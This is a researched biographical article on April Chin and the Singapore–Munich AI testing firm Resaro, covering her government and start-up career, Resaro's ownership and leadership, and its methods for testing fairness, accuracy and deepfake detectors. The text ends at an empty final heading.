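# April Chin: career and work at the Singapore AI testing firm Resaro

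## From Singapore's civil service to AI governance

April Chin is co-chief executive of Resaro, a company with headquarters in Singapore and Munich that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the organisations that buy, build or use them. Before working on AI, she was a policy official in the Singapore government. According to *April Chin*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), she began working on responsible AI in 2019 at BasisAI, a Singapore start-up. Testing of the kind Resaro does checks whether a particular AI system meets the principles that officials write, such as fairness in its decisions.

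Resaro provides AI assurance, which Chin (2025), in *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, defined as the techniques, processes and practices that aim to give confidence that an AI system functions as intended. One of those practices is third-party testing, in which a firm that neither built nor uses the system tests it. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The vendor promises accurate answers, but it also wants the sale, and the hospital may have no engineers who could check. The hospital therefore hires an outside firm to ask the chatbot a few thousand questions and report how often its answers are dangerous. The hospital then decides whether that rate is acceptable.

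The AI Verify Foundation cautions in its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a scheme for vetting testing firms, that an assessment covers only an agreed set of risks at the time of testing, and that the buyer remains responsible for any remaining risk. If the vendor updates the chatbot a month later, the old result is weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

Three Singapore institutions recur in Chin's career. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government body that regulates and promotes the digital sector, a role it describes in *Proof over promise with AI assurance* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, develops AI testing tools and brings together firms interested in them. Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, set up both Resaro and an earlier employer of Chin's.

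### The civil service years

The Singapore Administrative Service is the senior policy and leadership corps of the civil service. Its officers are generalists who typically move to a new ministry every few years, so those who may later run a ministry gain experience in several. Two official biographies illustrate such moves, although neither mentions the Administrative Service. Ng Chee Khern was a permanent secretary, the highest civil service rank, at the Ministry of Defence from May 2014 to April 2017. The next month Ng moved to the same rank in the Prime Minister's Office, with responsibility for digital government, according to the Civil Service College's *Ng Chee Khern*. Jill Wong held posts in the manpower, trade and defence ministries before becoming director of the government's Strategic Policy Office, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jill Wong*.

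Much less information is available about Chin. Her IAPP biography refers to "over a decade of experience" as an Administrative Service officer, working with senior officials and company executives on policy. The same wording appears in SICW's *Ms April Chin*, on a Singapore government event site, and in Tech Europe's *April Chin*, for a conference in June 2026, so the three pages are really one account, probably written by Chin or Resaro. An older biography, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Personal Data Protection Week 2022* (2022), describes her slightly differently, as having "served in the Singapore Civil Service and Administrative Service". The decade may therefore include years in the wider civil service as well as in the elite Administrative Service. None of these biographies names a ministry, dates a government post or mentions a degree.

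*Foresight 2014* (2014), a government publication from the Centre for Strategic Futures, lists an April Chin on the centre's staff as Senior Assistant Director and "a social worker by training". This is very probably the same person, though Chin's later biographies do not mention the centre. The identification is based on the name and the similarity of the work. The centre helped officials prepare for surprises, and the 2022 biography describes Chin's government work as anticipating "future disruptions for effective decision-making".

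The government set up the centre in early 2009 as a think tank within the Strategic Policy Office, which Wong directed. It was free to study matters that did not yet look urgent. The centre is now part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*.

Chin also co-wrote an article in the 2014 volume, with Adrian Kuah and Bai Huifen, about a trial of causal layered analysis. This method divides an issue into four layers: what people commonly say about it (the "litany"), the systems that produce it, the worldview behind those systems, and the underlying myths and metaphors. The centre tested the method on 8 May 2013 in a half-day workshop with 13 people from the public, private and community sectors. The workshop used material from Our Singapore Conversation, a national exercise in which the government asked citizens what future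 they wanted.

One of the workshop's topics was success. At the surface level, participants identified the familiar emphasis on paper qualifications and on careers in medicine or law. At successively deeper levels, they placed school streaming and national rankings, the assumption that life is a zero-sum game, and the image of the survival of the fittest. In the second half, they imagined Singapore in 2030 with a broader idea of success and an economy that "should exist to serve the people". Chin and her co-authors warned against generalising from one workshop to the country, and valued the workshop mainly for the outlying opinions that challenged officials' assumptions.

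The article has nothing to do with AI, but one remark in it contrasts with Chin's later work. According to the workshop, Singaporeans were uncomfortable with anything unquantifiable and had become obsessed with metrics and benchmarks. Chin's next employer worked on finding metrics for qualities such as fairness.

### BasisAI and governance-by-deployment

Liu Feng Yuan, BasisAI's co-founder and chief executive, had also come from the public sector, where he worked on Smart Nation, Singapore's programme for putting digital technology to public use. Liu told Emily Fang, in *[Tuning In] Liu Feng-Yuan on AI governance* that lawyers write the rules, and engineers who read them often reply, "I can't implement that." BasisAI's software platform, Bedrock, was meant to address this problem. Liu described it as an AI operating system, and it gave data scientists tools for building models and checks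 on those models.

According to her standard biography, Chin played "a pivotal role" in getting companies to adopt "governance-by-deployment", a phrase it does not define. BasisAI's *AI Governance* (2020), a white paper for business readers, uses a similar phrase, "governance-by-design", and ties it to machine learning operations (MLOps), the engineering practice of automating how a team releases models, tracks their versions and monitors them in use. Together, the two phrases suggest that rules should be built into the systems that deliver a model to its users, where an engineer cannot overlook them, as well as written in a policy document. The white paper names no individual authors, so it is evidence of the company's approach in Chin's time but cannot be treated as her own writing.

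BasisAI took Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework as a starting point. The framework has two guiding principles: AI should be human-centric, and decisions that AI makes or assists should be explainable, transparent and fair. It then sets out four areas for action:

- internal governance
- the degree of human involvement in decisions
- the management of operations
- communication with the people affected

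BasisAI praised it for being practical but complained that such principles, in Singapore and elsewhere, lacked clear definitions, which made them hard to implement.

A principle such as fairness takes a lot of work to turn into a check. In the hypothetical example below, a bank wants a model to approve or refuse loans. The steps follow BasisAI's white paper and Liu's account of Bedrock, but the figures are illustrative.

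First, the bank's leaders have to decide which differences in treatment they will not accept, such as those between men and women or between ethnic groups. BasisAI insisted that people must make this moral judgement and that software can only show its consequences.

Next the bank needs to choose a definition of fairness. BasisAI counted more than 20 mathematical definitions and noted that choosing one means violating aspects of others. Under one common definition, the model must approve the same share of applicants in each group. Under another, it must approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. Suppose 100 people apply from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 60 would. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve only the 140 people who would repay. It would meet the second definition because it approves every good borrower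 in both groups, but it would fail the first because it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The definition then needs a limit. Suppose the bank chooses equal approval rates and tolerates a gap of five percentage points. Its engineers can run the model on past applications it has not seen, compare the groups' approval rates, and halt the release if they differ by more than five points. The model with perfect foresight fails this test. Liu described this kind of check in Bedrock, which examined how each software application treated gender or ethnicity and kept it from going live if the treatment broke the rules.

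If a model fails the test, the managers have to reconsider the question. BasisAI recommended comparing a model built for maximum effectiveness with one built to be fair, and measuring how much less effective the fair one is. In the example, the bank could get within its limit by approving 15 more people from group B, all of whom would default. Approval rates would then be 80% and 75%, and the share of correct decisions would fall from 100% to 92.5%. The managers may accept that loss, or they may conclude that they chose the wrong definition of fairness. Liu thought that the organisation's leaders have to make this decision and that the software should show them the trade-off.

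BasisAI wanted oversight to continue after a model's release, with a record of the model's data sources, settings and version, monitoring for drift as conditions change, and the ability to return quickly to an earlier, safe version. It also advised companies to scrutinise higher-stakes uses of AI more closely, since not every use needs this much attention.

The approach has an advantage over a written code of conduct because it forces a company to define its terms and leaves a record that an auditor can inspect. Its weakness, which matters for Chin's later work, is that the company that wants to release the model also picks the definition, sets the limit and runs the test. The bank in the example could pass its own check by switching to the second definition. Bedrock could hold a data scientist to the company's rule, but an outsider would still have to ask whether the rule was a good one.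 BasisAI's white paper describes no customer whose model failed such a check, so it is hard to judge how strict the checks were in practice.

The biography credits Chin with leading "multidisciplinary initiatives" to turn governance frameworks into processes that business and technology teams could carry out. In her 2025 opening note, Chin recalled working with data scientists and engineers on her first AI testing framework five years earlier. That was around 2020, so probably at BasisAI, though she did not name the employer. The aim was to make governance frameworks executable, but the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. One side wanted interpretable machine learning, the other replied that its machine learning was already interpretable, and they could not agree on what the word meant. Chin compared the dispute to the song in which two people quarrel over how to pronounce "potato".

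BasisAI's white paper partly answers that quarrel. It breaks the demand into two tasks an engineer can attempt: identifying the main factors behind a model's decisions, and inspecting the model's treatment of individual cases as well as its overall behaviour. It is unknown whether Chin contributed to that formulation.

### Aicadium and the 2022 talk

Temasek launched Aicadium on 12 August 2021, with bases in Singapore and San Diego, to supply other companies with AI as a service, according to BigDATAwire's *Launch of Aicadium, a Global Centre of Excellence in AI Technologies* (2021). Global SWF's *Temasek Becomes Singapore Super-Incubator with a Suite of In-House Startups* (2021) reported that it was one of several start-ups Temasek was creating in-house. Aicadium later acquired BasisAI, and by July 2022 Chin was Aicadium's Strategic Partnerships Lead. The acquisition would explain her change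 of employer, although her biographies do not connect the two. The 2022 version goes straight from the civil service to Aicadium without mentioning BasisAI, and the current one goes from BasisAI to Resaro without mentioning Aicadium.

Aicadium mostly built AI products. Temasek gives the example of its computer vision software for aircraft maintenance at SIA Engineering Company. Chin worked on governance instead. According to her Future of Privacy Forum biography, she worked with industry, academics, regulators and policymakers on responsible AI policies, practices and products. This is close to what an official in a policy unit does, except that Chin now represented a company that sold AI.

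The clearest independent evidence of this work is a panel on 18 July 2022, "Operationalising AI Governance in Organisations: Why, What and How", held during the Personal Data Protection Week that Singapore's privacy regulator organises. IAPP lists it among the talks at its 2022 Asia Privacy Forum. Chin appeared with Lee Wan Sie, IMDA's director for AI and data innovation, and Josh Lee Kok Thong, who ran the Asia-Pacific office of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington-based non-profit. The panel's title matches the work at BasisAI described in her biography, and its line-up suggests that the organisers regarded her as someone who could speak for business on this subject beside the responsible government official. The programme does not record what she argued.

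Aicadium and IMDA also wrote a discussion paper together, which the AI Verify Foundation offers for download. The download page lists no authors and Chin's biographies do not mention the paper, so there is no basis for crediting her with it, though her job makes it plausible that she contributed.

Chin then joined Resaro, which Liu had co-founded. According to Techzi's *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai*, a brief newsletter summary and a weak source, she came from Aicadium along with other former Temasek executives. The summary also describes Aicadium as the buyer of Liu's earlier company, BasisAI, which would make Resaro the second start-up where Chin and Liu worked together.

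## How Resaro was founded, is led and tests AI systems

### Founders and funding

Resaro was founded in 2023 and has 17 employees, according to *Resaro*, a profile on the jobs site Built In Singapore. The name combines the first two letters of "responsible", "safe" and "robust", according to the company's *Our Story*.

Accounts of who founded Resaro differ. In a speech to a forum that Temasek and Resaro held in May 2025, Temasek's deputy chief executive, Chia Song Hwee, said that Temasek began looking closely at AI in 2019, saw potential demand for AI assurance, and kept reviewing when to offer it (Chia, 2025, *Investing in Trustworthy AI*). A note published with the speech states that Temasek founded Resaro, but Techzi calls Liu Feng Yuan a co-founder and names no others. Both accounts can be true, since an investment company can set up a business and recruit someone to build it.

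Liu had already promoted an independent testing business at Aicadium, where he was vice president for business development. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, he committed Aicadium to developing "third party AI test lab capabilities". Resaro may have grown out of that plan, but there is no public record of Aicadium transferring money, software or a shareholding to it. The documented link is the people who moved from Aicadium to Resaro. Techzi called Resaro's ties to both Temasek and Aicadium unclear. Temasek has since explained its role, but Aicadium's is still unknown.

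It is also uncertain whether Chin was a co-founder. According to Techzi, she joined Liu at Resaro, which implies that the company already existed. Early company pages called her "Managing Partner and CEO (Singapore)". A managing partner in a consultancy or law firm is usually one of the owners, so the title could mean that she helped to found Resaro. However, the standard biography that SICW and other event organisers use does not describe her as a founder. She was most likely a senior early recruit.

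Temasek's speech and note do not give the sum it invested or the share it holds. SGInnovate, a government-owned company that backs science and technology start-ups, also helped Resaro. Epicareer's *Computer Vision Engineer*, a job advertisement, describes Resaro as "a startup supported by SGInnovate". SGInnovate posted another advertisement on Resaro's behalf, *AI Scientist (Reinforcement Learning)*, for someone to stress-test systems that learn by trial and error. SGInnovate therefore helped with recruitment, but neither advertisement mentions an investment.

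Ownership matters because Resaro sells independent judgement. Temasek also established Temus, a digital services company with about 500 employees that became Resaro's partner in 2025. Under the partnership, as Resaro announced it, Temus designs AI governance frameworks and helps clients adopt AI, while Resaro evaluates the AI systems. Chin said the partnership would connect technical testing with governance requirements and business adoption. Resaro still counts as a third party, but because it and Temus have the same founder, a client who wants an outside check on Temus's work might reasonably ask what stake Temasek holds in each. Resaro mentioned in its announcement that Temasek established Temus but did not discuss any conflict of interest.

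### Two chief executives

Resaro gained a second chief executive when it expanded to Europe in early 2025, opening what it calls a co-headquarters in Munich. Resaro (2025) introduced Olly Salzmann as CEO (Germany) alongside Chin as CEO (Singapore). Chin still had the regional title in a February 2025 press article that Resaro republished, but the heading of her opening note for the forum in May 2025 gives her title as co-CEO.

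Later in 2025, when Resaro announced the appointment of a chief technology officer, it called both of them co-CEO. It also said Salzmann had joined as co-CEO, although the original announcement had given the title as CEO (Germany). The wording may therefore have changed without any change in either person's authority.

Salzmann had more than 20 years of experience in corporate technology and auditing, including as a partner at Deloitte Germany and IT audit director at Siemens. IT auditors check whether a company's systems and controls work as its managers believe they do, which is close to Resaro's business. Salzmann also co-founded KI Park, a Berlin-based AI association, and sits on its board. Chin had worked in government policy and AI governance.

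Chin welcomed the expansion as a way to "harness the strengths of Singapore and Europe". She wanted testing that could "travel across jurisdictions and bridge governance and technical teams". A company selling the same AI system in both places would rather not pay for two unrelated assessments. Her aim of bridging teams recalls the quarrel over interpretability that she had witnessed between governance and technical teams around 2020.

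Resaro has published no division of duties beyond the two regional titles. An undated Rise of AI speaker profile lists Oliver Salzmann as chief executive of Resaro Europe GmbH, a German limited company, so the European business has its own legal entity. According to the profile, he also founded aiterra, a company building data centres for AI, and is chief AI officer of KI Park.

Two other appointments strengthened Resaro's European side. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chief trust officer, joined with Salzmann and chairs the committee that writes European AI standards at the European Commission's request. Stanimir Arnaudov, the new chief technology officer, had led safety-critical software teams at BMW and a department of more than 100 engineers at the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall. He took charge of Resaro's technology strategy and testing platform.

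Chin was still co-CEO in May 2026, when Resaro reported that she had spoken with a Singapore government minister at a roundtable. Tech Europe also listed her as co-CEO for a conference on 1 June. The latest dated evidence for Salzmann is from 2025. Both probably still lead the firm in December 2026, since there is no report of either leaving, but no source dated late 2026 confirms it.

### A fairness test, step by step

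Resaro originally offered four services: evaluating AI systems, stress-testing them, advising on AI governance, and training executives and technical staff. The OECD catalogue entry *Resaro* lists these services and three 2024 assessments, which covered facial recognition, software that reads chest X-rays, and a tool that writes school testimonials.

In the third case, the client was GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds the government's digital services. Its tool, Appraiser, uses a large language model (LLM) to draft the testimonials that students need for university and scholarship applications. A teacher enters a student's achievements and a few descriptive notes, then edits the draft before the school's heads approve it.

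GovTech wanted to know whether the drafts favoured one gender or race. Earlier researchers had found that people writing references for doctors tended to call women "compassionate" and men "leaders", and that LLMs reproduced such habits. Teachers enter a student's gender in Appraiser so that it uses the right pronouns. They do not enter race, but a model can often infer it from a name. GovTech's *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials* describes how the agency and Resaro looked for bias.

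They created fictional student profiles by combining different personal qualities, extracurricular activities and academic results. They then attached eight names to the profiles, one for each combination of two genders and four races (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Eurasian). Because the same record appeared under different names, any systematic difference between the drafts had to come from the name or the stated gender. Appraiser generated 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if the names were used equally often.

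The testers then scored each testimonial in nine ways. One language model rated how positive it sounded and another rated how formal it was. For the other seven scores, the testers calculated the percentage of the testimonial's adjectives that fell into each of seven categories psychologists use to study gender stereotypes, such as assertiveness, leadership competence, concern for others and emotional sensitivity.

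The next step was a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors on one score. In outline, the testers estimated this equation for each of the nine scores:

score = a + b₁(female) + b₂(Malay) + b₃(Indian) + b₄(Eurasian) + effects of the student's record + error

The term "female" equals 1 for a girl and 0 for a boy, and the race terms work the same way, with Chinese students as the baseline. So b₁ is the average difference between the testimonials of girls and boys with the same record. For example, a b₁ of −3 for leadership adjectives would mean that the share of these words was three percentage points lower in girls' testimonials than in boys'. The testers looked for coefficients that were large enough to matter and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

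GovTech reported no significant differences by gender or race on any of the nine scores. Some differences in style were weakly significant, but GovTech judged them negligible in size. The testers also checked combinations of gender and race, in case the tool treated Malay girls, for instance, differently from both Malay boys and other girls. They found no significant differences there either.

The method did detect the influence of the students' records, since drafts were significantly more likely to contain assertive adjectives when a profile mentioned a competitive nature. This makes it less likely that the null result came from scores too crude to register a difference.

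The testers also read a sample of the drafts and found problems that the scores did not reflect. A small proportion contained invented characteristics, and the model failed to interpret some local terms correctly, such as EAGLES, a Singapore award for achievement, leadership and service. GovTech relied on teachers to catch the invented details and planned prompts encouraging teachers to supply enough information.

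The agency's conclusion that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials" goes further than the evidence. The test used one name for each combination of gender and race, so the results may partly reflect those particular names. Counting adjectives can also miss bias in verbs or in which achievements a draft puts first. The invented profiles gave boys and girls identical notes, but a real teacher may describe them differently, and Appraiser could pass that bias on.

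*Resaro's Bias Audit*, an account of the same work in a UK government collection of assurance examples, lists further limits. The audit depended on Resaro's access to the system and might not represent the whole process in which schools would use it. It would also need to be repeated as the underlying model and the students changed.

GovTech's later *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in August 2026, applies the same design to a wide range of language models, again with 3,520 profiles. Its fairness score reflects the largest significant effect of gender or ethnicity, so lower is better. The average is 0.275, and the ranked models' scores range from 0.0003 to 0.9223. Many models therefore write differently for different names, so Appraiser's clean result may not hold if GovTech changes the model behind it.

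### Testing whether answers are correct

Resaro also measures qualities other than fairness. For Singapore Airlines, it tested whether a search assistant on the airline's public website gave correct and complete answers. The assistant retrieves relevant documents from the airline's databases, and an LLM writes an answer from them. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test set of 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

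Resaro used an LLM to break each answer, and the corresponding reference answer, into separate factual claims. A second LLM step then compared the two lists. Suppose the reference answer to a question about baggage contains four facts, and the assistant makes five claims, three of which match. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 3/5, or 60%. Its recall, the share of the reference facts that it included, is 3/4, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

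F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

Because a low score doesn't identify the cause of a problem, Resaro also checked whether the assistant had retrieved the right documents and whether its claims came from them. If the assistant hadn't retrieved the right document, the airline would need to improve the search. If it had the document but invented a baggage allowance, the fault would be in how the LLM wrote the answer.

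Resaro published this method in a form that outsiders can copy, but without the airline's scores, so they cannot tell how well the assistant performed. The airline had to decide what score was good enough. Resaro acknowledged that the test treated every claim as equally important, although a wrong visa requirement could harm a traveller far more than a wrong detail about a meal. It also suggested asking each question several times in future, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

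Another client, Tookitaki, makes an assistant for money-laundering investigators. From its work with Tookitaki, Resaro reported in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same LLM could pass or fail a test for invented content depending on the system around it. A developer's results for the LLM alone may therefore not apply to the finished application, which is a good reason to test the application itself.

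### The testing platform and defence work

In December 2024, Resaro wrote about human values and safeguards on its home page. As of December 2026, it writes the page for engineers and the executives who decide whether to release a system, and promises "Go/no-go decisions leaders can defend". The company history on its website still mentions the need for safeguards.

Resaro's main product is now the Approved Intelligence Platform, software that a client's engineers can run themselves. They load text or images, and the platform checks the data for duplicates, broken files and gaps. It can fill some gaps with synthetic examples, such as a street photograph altered to show fog, snow or low light. The engineers then choose metrics and set the minimum acceptable results.

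After that, the tests can run automatically whenever someone changes the AI system's code. Suppose a team requires its drone-spotting camera system to detect 90% of drones in fog. If an update raised the detection rate in clear weather but lowered it to 85% in fog, the platform would fail the update even if the average had improved. Managers receive a report that traces each result to the data, test and threshold behind it, according to Resaro's *APPROVED INTELLIGENCE™ PLATFORM*.

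Such frequent testing addresses a weakness of one-off audits, which soon go out of date. But when the client runs the platform, chooses the metrics and sets the thresholds, the testing is no longer third-party. BasisAI's Bedrock had the same limitation. Resaro itself argues in *PROVE IT. SHIP IT* that internal testing "does not meet the independence standard" that regulators, auditors and corporate clients expect.

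Resaro sells a separate service to clients who need independent evidence. The client describes the system's purpose, gives Resaro access and some initial test data, and chooses a governance framework. Resaro's engineers then test the system, including with unusual cases and deliberate attacks. They deliver a report that links their findings to the framework's requirements and recommends fixes.

The platform can also run on a network with no outside connection, which suits organisations with secret data. Resaro calls itself a "dual-use AI assurance provider" in *Careers*, meaning it tests AI with both civilian and military uses. Its clients include government and military organisations, according to its job advertisement *Senior/AI Engineer*.

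Resaro's *Sitemap* lists articles on testing computer vision for counter-drone systems, on a 2024 award from an accelerator run by Cap Vista (the investment arm of Singapore's defence technology agency), and on a partnership with TUM Venture Labs in Munich to speed up "defence-ready AI innovation". The titles show that Resaro's defence work began before Arnaudov arrived from Rheinmetall, but they include no test results.

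Resaro also makes Resaro Clarity, a product for testing deepfake detectors, the programs that try to recognise AI-generated forgeries. According to a directory entry from IMDA, Clarity generates fake video, audio, images and text with more than 30 algorithms, which the company updates every quarter. It can add noise and compression to imitate files that circulate online, and a client can then measure how many of the fakes its detector catches. Resaro supplies Clarity only to evaluators.

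## Public roles and arguments about AI testing

### Chin's own posts and Resaro's roles

Outside Resaro, Chin is a Futures Fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, part of the National University of Singapore, and an Advisor-Expert at the Chandler Institute of Governance, according to her IAPP biography. The institute is a Singapore non-profit that helps governments carry out their policies better, according to *Kenneth Sim*, Bloomberg CityLab's profile of one of its managing directors.

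Neither institution appears to have published Chin's duties or start date. The fellowship may belong to the school's executive education programme, which had an arm called Singapore Futures in 2021. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Reimagining SG75* (2021) describes a five-day online competition the programme ran that year, in which young people imagined the country in 2040. The competition resembles a 2013 workshop that Chin helped to write up, where participants imagined Singapore in 2030, but nothing connects her with the competition.

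Other roles listed beside Chin's name belong to Resaro. The company describes itself as a founding and premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, and it has worked on two of the foundation's open-source toolkits. It contributed testing algorithms to AI Verify, which is for conventional models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It also tried out early versions of Project Moonshot, an LLM evaluation toolkit released in May 2024.

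Resaro was also a tester in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The ground rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* barred organisations from acting as testers for applications they had built or deployed. Testers had to run technical tests rather than check whether the organisation followed the right procedures, and they had to test the whole application as well as the model inside it. Resaro's work with Tookitaki, the maker of the anti-money-laundering assistant, was part of the pilot.

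### The 2025 forum and the 2026 session

On 26 May 2025, Temasek and Resaro brought together 35 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss "Assurance for Rapid AI Adoption". They met under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. In her opening note, Chin said the organisers wanted people to raise matters that were "under-discussed, inconvenient, or unresolved", and to understand why they disagreed about values and acceptable risks.

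Resaro then published a report on the forum, which it presented as a synthesis of themes and tensions, "not as a consensus document", so the report isn't evidence that the 35 participants agreed with Chin or with each other. The forum's title also presupposed that rapid adoption was desirable, which some members of civil society might have wanted to debate.

On 19 May 2026, Resaro held a closed working session in Singapore with Partnership on AI, a non-profit it had joined in October 2025. Partnership on AI has 145 partner organisations from the technology industry, academia and civil society. About 45 practitioners drafted measures of quality for real uses of AI. Chin also took part in a conversation with Jasmin Lau, Singapore's Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, and Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI's chief executive. Resaro reported that Lau urged early adopters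 of AI to share what they learned across sectors, but it did not report what Chin said.

*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a report by Partnership on AI and Resaro, was also launched at the session. It is the fourth in a series on the assurance industry. Resaro led the work and used the report to present its own testing method, so it is the company's case for that method, not an outside review. The report is good evidence of Resaro's views, but it lists no individual authors, and Chin may not have written any of it.

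Chin has also spoken at IAPP's 2025 Asia conference and Singapore International Cyber Week, on CNA television, and on a Tech Europe panel called "Why AI Still Doesn't Work". Chin spoke in ATxSG's *Tech Talk* on testing alongside Lee Wan Sie, who by then was also the AI Verify Foundation's executive director.

### Chin's case for testing

Chin's argument starts with a language problem she saw when governance staff and engineers disagreed over whether a model was "interpretable". In her 2025 note, she concluded that both sides wanted "innovative and trustworthy AI". She thought organisations' current ways of working were not designed to produce it.

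The 2026 report gives clearer examples of how people interpret the same term differently. Engineers who have to make a model explainable may produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the result, while governance staff may expect a justification they could give to someone affected by the decision. Fairness can mean balanced accuracy to one person and access for disabled users to another.

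These examples suggest that Chin's comparison with the pronunciation of "potato" understates the difficulty. People who pronounce the word differently still mean the same vegetable, but a saliency map would not satisfy a customer who wants to know why the bank refused them a loan. An organisation has to decide which of the two it needs, or pay for both.

Chin also argues that testing can connect technical, business and governance staff by forcing them to make such decisions. In RagTech's *Demystifying AI Assurance* (2025), an interview at a conference organised by the French public investment bank Bpifrance, she had to define assurance without using words such as "safety" or "risk". She called it the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system "meets the expectations of your stakeholders". Resaro serves three groups of stakeholders: operators who use a system,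 engineers who build it, and practitioners who check that people use it properly and comply with the rules.

Resaro's method for connecting these groups is the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI). It was the basis for a 2026 test for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The ministry wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about its crime statistics, which it had long published as a PDF of several hundred pages. A state election was weeks away, so a wrong answer about crime could have caused a political row.

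Resaro tested the chatbot against 12 quality indicators, including factual accuracy, handling of misspelled questions, bias, and resistance to users who try to override its instructions. Each indicator is a question in ordinary language with five possible answers, graded A to E, and scores from automated tests determine the grade. For example, if an A for accuracy required 98% of the chatbot's claims to be correct and a B required 95%, a chatbot that scored 96% would get a B. A minister could then decide whether a B is good enough without knowing how the engineers calculated it.

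ASQI does not combine the indicators into a single score, because high accuracy could then hide poor security. The minister received the 12 grades, while ministry staff could examine individual questions and answers. The chatbot went live, and Partnership on AI and Resaro say it has performed as expected since. They did not publish the grades.

The method gives each group information it can use, which supports Chin's argument. But much of the judgement now goes into setting the boundaries between grades, and a minister who sees a B may never ask why 95% was enough. Chin's list of stakeholders also omits people who are affected by a system but neither run nor check it. For example, citizens whom the chatbot could mislead about crime depend on the ministry to anticipate that risk.

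Chin also argues that evidence from tests speeds up adoption. When Resaro joined the pilot in February 2025, she said it aimed to "accelerate AI adoption" by giving organisations technical evidence of their applications' performance, safety and security. The 2026 report explains that buyers usually see a vendor's demonstration and its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers can tune their products to pass. Since buyers cannot tell a good system from a weak one, a vendor gains little by building a better one. Independent tests would let buyers identify and choose the better product.

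However, the same report describes organisations that, for fear of falling behind competitors, rush to deploy AI before anyone has verified that it works. This weakens the claim about speed, because testing would slow those organisations down, as it often should.

In one of the report's examples, Resaro tested a legal research tool that finds relevant cases and legislation and writes an answer from them. The tool's claims were mostly faithful to the sources it had found, but it often failed to find the most relevant ones. A lawyer could have received a well-supported answer that missed the leading case. The test revealed more work for the tool's engineers, which was worth knowing even if it caused delays.

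In another case, Resaro evaluated software that picks out abnormal chest X-rays, and a healthcare provider then piloted it. Resaro chose these examples and did not compare them with similar projects that went untested, so they cannot show that testing saved time. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that evidence helps organisations adopt good systems and avoid bad ones.

In Resaro's account of its work with the foundation, Chin argued that open-source tools give AI companies a more equal chance to innovate responsibly. Resaro has released ASQI and ASQI Engineer, a program that runs the tests, as open source. A start-up can therefore run the same tests as a large competitor without paying for a licence, and outsiders can inspect how the tests work.

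Free software still requires expertise to use, though. Resaro also tested LawNet AI, a legal research tool built by the Singapore Academy of Law, in a later IMDA programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* reported that general-purpose testing software was not built for specialised fields such as law. A newer judgment can supersede an old one, and a small change in a question can change the correct answer. A test that ignores this will miss errors that a lawyer would notice at once.

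Resaro uses AI models to judge answers and create test data, but Chin said in the RagTech interview that confidence ultimately comes from experienced experts who care about the integrity of the tests. A start-up that cannot afford such experts will get less from the free tools than a bank will. Resaro sells a testing platform and expert services, so it stands to gain if its method spreads. ETSI, a European standards body, is now preparing ASQI as a standard.

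All these arguments concern AI systems that organisations already use or plan to use. Chin does not seem to have spoken publicly about risks specific to the most advanced AI models, such as loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop a highly capable system. Her Resaro colleague Miguel Fernandes contributed to the Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Hallensleben, Resaro's chief trust officer, contributed to the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers loss of control (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Contributors took part as individuals, so their participation does not indicate Chin's opinion.

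### Accreditation for testing firms

A company that wants an outside test of an AI system has to judge whether the tester is qualified. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the AI Verify Foundation created the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the scheme on 18 May 2026. It built on the 2025 pilot, which was partly meant to prepare for accreditation.

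The AI Verify Foundation set five criteria. A firm must show that it can perform the tests it offers, measured against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing LLM applications. It needs a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore. It also needs sustainable finances and the staff and systems to take on work. The foundation checks that the firm can deliver the services it advertises. Firms that only sell testing software do not qualify, because the scheme is for those that offer testing as a service.

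Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply again. IMDA announced the first five accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that the scheme recognises specific skills and that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system. The article does not specify which skills Resaro demonstrated.

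The scheme gives Resaro outside support for its claim to be competent. It also has commercial value, because the foundation offers to introduce accredited firms to possible customers.

### What a test cannot cover

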